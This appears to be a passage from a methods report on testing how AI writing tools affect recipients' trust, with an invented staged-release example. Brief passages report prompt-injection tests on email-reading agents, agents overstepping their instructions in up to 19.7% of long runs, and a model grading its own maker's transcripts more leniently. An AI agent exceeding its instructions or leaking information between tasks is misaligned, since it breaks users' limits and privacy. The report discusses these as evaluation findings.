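Showing equivalence takes at least as many people as finding a difference. If the two trust rates were identical, a test with a 5-point margin would need about 1,700 people per arm for 80% power, and a test with a 3-point margin would need about 4,700. With 180 people per arm, the narrowest margin a researcher could expect to meet is about 15 points. The margin matters more than any other choice in a test meant to show that a product is harmless, because a company that picks a wide one can make almost any product appear safe.

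### Rounds, dropouts and plans made in advance

Playing several rounds gives more data per person, but less than the number of rounds suggests. In Godazgar and colleagues' ten-round bargaining game, the standard deviation of payoffs in single rounds was 59 pence. If a player's rounds had been independent, averaging ten of them would have reduced this to 19 pence, but it fell only to 36 pence because players who did well in one round tended to do well in the next. Ten rounds therefore gave about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The three members of each group also shared one pot, so the analysis treated the 776 groups as the independent units. Adding people usually increases precision more than adding rounds, so the better reason to repeat rounds is to see whether people change as they learn how a partner behaves.

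Dropouts can create an effect where there is none. Suppose trust is 56% in both arms, but 5% of the people who receive AI-assisted messages find them irritating and quit, and all of them would have answered "no". Among those who remain, trust is 56/95, or 59%. The tool appears to raise trust by 3 points because the people who disliked it left. A researcher should report how many people left each arm and treat leaving as an outcome.

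The problem is worse in groups. Godazgar and colleagues lost 149 participants solely because someone else in their group had left. If each person independently has a 5% chance of leaving, about 14% of three-person groups and 64% of twenty-person groups will lose at least one member. A community experiment should keep measuring the members who stay.

Researchers also exclude participants, as when Godazgar and colleagues removed 84 people who could not say afterwards which opponents carried an AI label. That gives a cleaner estimate of how people react to a label they have noticed, but some users of a real product will overlook the label. For a launch decision, the main result should therefore be the intent-to-treat effect, which includes those users. Researchers can then use the random offer as an instrument to estimate the effect of using the feature, as in the smart-reply study, provided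 that other people's tools don't also influence the outcome.

Without a preregistered plan, researchers can choose among analyses after seeing the results, often without noticing. A company that tracks 20 unrelated measures, none of which the feature affects, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one significant change.

Godazgar and colleagues list their departures from their plan, which show how much small decisions can matter. They had planned one-sided tests but reported two-sided ones. For the hypothesis that players keep more points when they share a deal with an AI, this raised the *p*-value from 0.044 to 0.089, making the result non-significant. Their plan also set the equivalence margin at 0.20 standard deviations without saying which standard deviation to use. The test gave *p* = 0.051 with the one they chose and 0.002 with another.

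A preregistered study can still be too small to detect the effect it predicts. Bogliacino and colleagues preregistered the prediction that AI promises would earn less trust than human messages, but their study had about a one-in-six chance of detecting a 5-point gap. For an AI writing tool, a useful plan specifies the most important outcome for recipients, the unit of randomisation and the largest loss of trust, in points, that the company would accept, then calculates the sample size from those choices.

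## Assembling a test before release

Most major releases of a large language model come with a system card, in which the developer describes how it tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, has more than 200 pages on subjects from biological weapons to the model's own welfare. It has no section on how AI-written messages change the way recipients treat the senders.

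### What developers test now

The broadest test in the card is an automated audit. In about 4,100 sessions, one AI model invents situations and plays the people in them, and another scores the new model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Many of these, such as warmth, flattery and deception, concern the user. The dimension closest to a recipient's interests is "unsanctioned third-party contact", which means messaging someone on the user's behalf without permission. It would detect an assistant that emailed a landlord unasked, but not one whose approved emails made landlords less willing to trust their tenants. The effect of a reply button also depends on product details, such as whether the sender has to read the draft, but Anthropic mainly tested the model itself.

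OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an appendix on "dots", agents that work in the background and follow up by text message, email and Slack. Because dots read other people's messages, OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could hijack them. No attack succeeded in 100 runs, each with 500 simulated emails, 166 of them malicious. OpenAI also tested an automatic reviewer designed to block messages the user hasn't authorised. These tests cover risks to the user and the user's data, but they don't measure what a colleague thinks of someone whose agent sends three reminders, even if the reminders are polite and authorised.

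Anthropic published its next card in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, has 37 headings, and none concerns recipients' trust in senders. The commentary concentrates on what is new, so this is only weak evidence about the card itself.

Developers do test for one social effect, attachment to the AI. In 2025, OpenAI added a test of whether ChatGPT's answers encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It also trains its models not to present themselves to users under 18 as a substitute for real relationships. Both measures address the relationship between a user and an AI.

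*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divided evaluation into three layers: what a system can produce, what happens when people interact with it, and its effects on society. It found that most existing tests covered only the first. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argued that tests of single answers miss harms that build up over repeated use, and that evaluators should measure effects on people. Both schemes make it easy to overlook the recipients of AI-written messages, because studies of users leave them out and studies of society are too coarse to pick them up.

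Some researchers have since run the kind of test these proposals call for. Three of the four researchers who ran Röttger and colleagues' study of distorted opinions work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of the team that ran the chip-trading game (Zhu, Thain and colleagues) work at Google DeepMind. That team recommends evaluating AI assistance at the level of the group. Both teams published their experiments as research, not as tests a product must pass before release.

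### What to record

A test of an AI intermediary needs to measure its effects on recipients and bystanders as well as users. Six measures cover most of the effects that experiments have found.

| Measure | How to record it | Cheapest setting that captures it |
|---|---|---|
| Money sent and returned | A trust game after a conversation, comparing what A sends to partners who return more than a third and to partners who don't | Pairs |
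| Blame | Each person divides 100% of the responsibility for an outcome, with "the app" as an option in every condition | Pairs |
| Believed use | A question at the very end about how much of the other person's text AI wrote | Pairs |
| Continued cooperation | Contributions to a shared pot over several meetings | Groups |
| Effects on non-users | The same measures for members from whom the experimenter withheld the tool at random | Groups |
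| Behaviour after withdrawal | Further meetings after the experimenter removes the tool | Groups |

These details guard against errors made in earlier studies. In Hohenstein and Jung's lifeboat experiment, only students with the AI tool could blame it, so this test offers "the app" to everyone. The question about whether people believe AI was used has to come last because asking about AI makes them suspicious.

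### An invented feature

The following example shows how a company could use these measures. The company, the feature and all its results are invented.

A messaging app helps residents of apartment buildings arrange repairs, settle complaints and split bills. The company wants to add a button that turns a few words typed by a resident, such as "yes, maybe next week", into a full reply that the resident can send, edit or discard. About 20 people use the app in each building, and they write mostly to one another.

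Before testing begins, the company chooses its main outcome, the share of residents who say they could rely on most of their neighbours to keep their word, now 60%. It decides to launch the button everywhere only if the data rule out a drop of more than 3 points, or about three residents in every five buildings. It also fixes a rule for each stage, so that nobody can move a threshold after a disappointing result.

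### Screening the drafts

The cheapest stage uses models that predict readers' impressions, like those Röttger and colleagues trained to pick less distorting drafts. Volunteers supply 400 messages they received, the few words they would have typed into the button for each, and the replies they actually wrote. The button drafts replies from those few words, and the prediction models score both sets of replies for warmth and for how firmly the writer seems to commit. The company requires the button's average on each measure to be within 5 points of the volunteers' average on a 100-point scale.

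Röttger and colleagues' paragraph model was off by about 6 points on average, so it is a poor guide to any single message but a better guide to the average of many. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 7.7 points, and if they are also independent, the average over 400 messages has a standard error of 7.7/√400, or about 0.4 points. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all run in the same direction, as they would if the model always overrated the warmth of AI text.

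In the invented test, the button raises apparent warmth by 4 points and apparent commitment by 11, so it fails. For example, it rewrites "Yes, maybe next week" as "Absolutely, I'll get that sorted next week!" The company changes the button so that it leaves dates, sums and promises blank for the resident to fill in. The shifts fall to 3 and 2 points, and the button goes on to the next stage.

A company that keeps revising a feature until it passes will also select drafts that pass only because the prediction model misjudged them. It therefore needs new human readers to check the final version, as Röttger and colleagues did. It also needs suitable training data. Their paragraph model learned from 6,756 paragraphs about British politics, each rated by about ten people, so a model trained on that data may misjudge a message about a blocked drain.

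Screening finds drafts that misrepresent their sender, but it doesn't show what a neighbour writes back or how the neighbour reacts if they suspect a machine wrote the message.

### Simulated participants

A language model can simulate the neighbour's response. The company describes a resident to the model, shows it a message and asks whether that resident would rely on what the writer says. The company can repeat this thousands of times in an afternoon.

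Evidence on how well such simulations match people is mixed. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments. The simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.85. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulated versions of real people from two-hour interviews. These matched the people's answers to a general social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. They predicted choices in economic games less well, and those games are closer to what a trust test needs.

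Testing with only AI agents can also mislead a company about a tool that people can choose not to use. In the chip-trading game, all-AI groups did better than groups of people without help, but people gained almost nothing when the same model advised them.

Simulated recipients have two further weaknesses in a test of trust. The first is that people who read a suspicious message may doubt the next one too, and a simulation without memory can't reproduce this. *Personality engineering with AI agents* counts it as an advantage that an agent can start a new negotiation unaffected by a hostile one. The second is bias towards machine text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, so a company should at least use a different developer's model to play the recipient. Anthropic also declined to draw a conclusion from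 its own test of AI-run influence campaigns, partly because the targets were simulated.

*Personality engineering with AI agents* recommends combining large simulated samples with small human ones. In a simple version of this method, people read a random selection of the messages that the simulated readers rated. The corrected effect is

*h* − *λ*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

where *h* is the effect among people, *s*₁ the simulated effect on the messages those people read, and *s*₂ the simulated effect on all the messages. The difference between *s*₁ and *s*₂ shows whether the people happened to get an unusual set of messages. The weight *λ* is roughly the correlation between people's answers and the simulated ones. If the correlation is zero, the simulation has no influence on the result.

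In the invented test, simulated neighbours read 5,000 messages and give the writers trust ratings 3 points higher when the button drafted the reply. The company then pays 400 people to read one message each. Their trust ratings are 1 point lower when the button drafted the reply, while the simulated neighbours' ratings for the same 400 messages are 4 points higher. With a correlation of 0.5, the corrected effect is −1 − 0.5 × (4 − 3) = −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7.

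With a correlation of 0.5, the simulation of 5,000 readers removes a quarter of the variance, so 400 people provide about as much information as 530 would without it. The company can therefore use this stage only to reject bad features, not to approve good ones. Its rule was to stop if the corrected loss exceeded 8 points. The loss did not, so testing of the button continues.

Simulations are better suited to agents that bargain, because money is easier to score than trust. Zhu, Sun and colleagues simulated haggling over 50 products, with five budgets per product and up to 30 rounds per negotiation. One additional model extracted the latest price, and another judged whether the buyer had accepted. A company could use this method to find an agent that overspends its user's budget, without recruiting anyone. But a deal counts as a success in such a test even if the other side would refuse to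 do business with the user again.

### Conversations between pairs

In the next stage, both partners are real people. The company recruits 1,600 pairs of strangers and gives the button to one person in half of the pairs. Each pair agrees by chat how to split a repair bill, then plays a trust game in which the person without the button, player A, can send up to 10 points. The company also randomises whether A learns that the partner could use AI.

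| Invented result | Without button | With button |
|---|---|---|
| Points A sends, on average | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Points sent to partners who return more than a third | 6.2 | 6.25 |
| Points sent to other partners | 4.6 | 4.75 |
| Responsibility A assigns to the app after a failed negotiation | 5% | 9% |

The company had set two conditions. First, the data had to rule out a fall of more than half a point in what A sends. They do, because the 90% interval for the change runs from −0.2 to +0.4. Second, the data had to rule out A losing half of the ability to tell reliable partners from unreliable ones. The gap between the second and third rows measures this ability, and it shrinks from 1.6 points to 1.5. The interval for this change runs from −0.7 to +0.5, which rules out a fall of 0.8, half of the original gap. The gap might well have closed if the button had made promises for its users.

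The blame result shows why the company offered "the app" as an option to everyone, including people without the button. Those people still assigned the app 5% of the responsibility, so the button accounts for only about 4 of the 9 points.

Paired conversations show how recipients respond to real messages when money is at stake. But because the partners never meet again, they have no reputation to lose and no time to learn that warm replies are now easy to produce.

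### Groups that keep meeting

Neighbours meet repeatedly, so the company recruits 150 groups of five people to chat once a week for six weeks. After each chat, every member decides how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. In a third of the groups nobody has the button, in another third three randomly chosen members have it, and in the rest everyone has it. The company removes the button before the sixth week.

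The company has to randomise whole groups because, as in the chip-trading game, one person's use of AI affects everyone in the group. Zhu, Thain and colleagues point out that every trade in that game changes which trades remain possible, and every offer reveals something about what the other player wants. Withholding the button at random from two members of a group also means that the people without help haven't chosen to go without it, as they had in the game.

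Longer tests can also expose faults in the AI system itself. When OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the opening and closing ones from five to ten, the share of runs in which dots overstepped their instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. One example was carrying information between unrelated tasks. In an apartment building, the button might mention one neighbour's complaint in a reply to another. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has limited coverage of very long sessions and of situations with several AI agents.

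In the fifth week of the invented test, members contribute 12.0 tokens in groups without the button and 11.6 in groups where everyone has it, a difference well within chance. Each week, members also divide ten bonus points among the other four. In the mixed groups, people with the button receive 10.2 points on average and people without it 9.7, which could also be chance. But when the button disappears, contributions fall to 9.7 in the groups where everyone had it and barely change, at 11.9, in the groups that never had it. Perhaps people had come to rely on the drafts for the friendly parts of their messages, and their partners noticed the change.

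With 50 groups in each condition, the standard error of these comparisons is about 0.8 tokens, so the experiment would usually detect a loss of 2.2 tokens but often miss a loss of 1. The company had therefore decided to treat the results of this stage as warnings. It would add a withdrawal test to the release if contributions fell by at least 1.5 tokens more in the groups that lost the button than in those that never had it. Contributions fell by 1.9 tokens in the groups that lost the button and by 0.1 in those that never had it, a difference of 1.8.

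### A staged release

The last stage takes place in the app. The company first switches the button on in 40 buildings for two weeks, to catch faults such as a reply that goes to the wrong neighbour. It then randomly divides 960 other buildings into three equal groups. Nobody gets the button in the first group, half of the residents get it in the second, and everyone gets it in the third. The company surveys residents after one, two, four and six months.

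If the company stopped whenever any of the four surveys showed a loss at the usual 5% level, it would have about a 13% chance of stopping a harmless feature. The simplest correction is a stricter threshold of 1.25% at each survey, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The launch decision doesn't need this correction, because the company makes it only once, at six months, and the earlier surveys can only stop the release.

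None of the surveys triggers the stopping rule. After six months, trust is 60.0% in buildings without the button and 58.1% in buildings where everyone has it. The loss of 1.9 points has a standard error of 1.2 points, so it isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). The button still fails under this company's rule, which requires ruling out a loss of 3 points, because the loss could be as large as 3.9. A company without a plan might announce that the button had no significant effect on trust and launch it.

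In buildings where half of the residents have the button, trust is 60.3% among people with it and 58.2% among people without it. From an ordinary A/B test, the company could have wrongly concluded that the button raised trust by about 2 points.

| Stage | Rule fixed in advance | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | No impression shifts by more than 5 points | Commitment up 11, then 2 after a redesign | Redesign, then continue |
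| Simulated readers, corrected with 400 people | Stop if the loss exceeds 8 points | Loss of 1.5 | Continue |
| Pairs | Rule out a fall of 0.5 points sent and a fall of 0.8 in the gap between reliable and unreliable partners | Both ruled out | Continue |
| Groups | Test withdrawal in the release if contributions fall by 1.5 tokens more than in groups that never had the button | 1.8 tokens more | Add the test |
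| Staged release | Launch only if a loss of more than 3 points is ruled out | Loss of 1.9, possibly 3.9 | Don't launch |

The company switches the button off in all the test buildings and surveys residents again two months later. Trust is only 0.5 points lower in the buildings where everyone had the button than in those that never had it, and the data rule out a lasting loss of more than 3 points. The company decides to test a narrower button that drafts only routine replies, such as confirming a time. This fits Falip and Gauducheau's finding that students were happiest to use suggested replies for simple confirmations.

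Only the release stage measures neighbours who know each other and will go on living near each other. But it is slow and exposes thousands of people to a feature that may harm them.

### Recipients who never agreed

Participants in the laboratory stages agree to take part. In the staged release, a resident may choose to use the button, but the neighbour who reads the draft has not agreed to take part, and neither has the neighbour whose message the button may need to read to draft a reply.

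Testing before launch is arguably kinder than launching untested, because it exposes fewer people. That is a reason to test, but not to keep the test secret, even though companies routinely change their products without asking everyone affected. The company could ask each residents' association for permission before including a building, tell every resident about the study, and let anyone switch off AI drafting in conversations with them. People who switch it off should stay in the analysis, because leaving them out would remove those who dislike AI drafting most.

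Telling people that AI may be involved complicates the test, since Zhu and Molnar found that merely mentioning AI lowers readers' opinion of a sender. The company can keep the comparison fair by giving the same notice in all 960 buildings, including those without the button. The notice would be true there too, because residents can already paste messages into a chatbot. The comparison then measures the button's effect among people who know that AI may be involved, as they would if the company announced the feature openly.

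### Norms and models that keep changing

A six-month test only measures people's reactions during those six months. If drafted replies become normal, recipients may stop minding them, or they may start to discount all kind messages. The company can leave the button out of some buildings for a year or two after launch and keep surveying residents. This shows how the button's effect changes over time, but not what residents would be like in a world without AI, because they also get AI-written messages from elsewhere.

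OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 draws a related distinction between tests before launch, which concentrate on conversations close to the worst case, and measurements after launch, which show how common a problem is and how users' behaviour shifts. For effects on recipients, the later measurements may matter more, because the models of adaptation predict that the harm grows as people learn.

The AI models change even faster than the norms. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, then announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A six-month release test that began with Fable 5 would still have been running when the second replacement appeared.

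Much of what the test measures doesn't depend on the model version, however. How people react when they believe AI wrote a message depends on the recipients, and the button's design stays the same when the model behind it changes. The wording of the drafts does depend on the model, but the cheapest stage of the test checks that. The company can screen every new version and repeat the paired conversations only if the drafts' average impressions have moved by more than an agreed amount. New versions can differ noticeably. For example, Anthropic's audit scored Mythos 5.1 lower for warmth than Mythos 5. In the release itself, the company can define what it is testing as the button with its usual updates, not as one particular model.

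### Why a company would bother

The strongest objection to such a test is commercial. Writers preferred the drafts that exaggerated their opinions more, so Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build less distorting assistants unless someone resolves that trade-off. Developers have even less incentive to run a test that might stop a popular feature.

The main obstacle to testing is probably delay, which costs the invented company more than the tests do, especially if a competitor launches a similar button immediately. If readers earn $1 each, members of pairs $5 and members of groups $10 a session, the company pays participants about $60,000 in total before the staged release.

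A company's incentives depend on who its customers are. In the invented app, the sender and the recipient use the same service, so a company that damages trust between neighbours loses some of its own users. An employer that buys a writing tool for its staff is in a similar position, because its employees write to one another. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot is in a different position, because a landlord who reads a tenant's polished email may never use the product. For chatbots, the pressure would have to come from large buyers or regulators.

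Outside testers could run the screening, simulation and paired stages with only ordinary access to the product. Anthropic already has external evaluators examine its models for severe risks, and it acknowledges that they, rather than its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents. The staged release would need the company's cooperation, because only the company can decide at random which buildings get the button.
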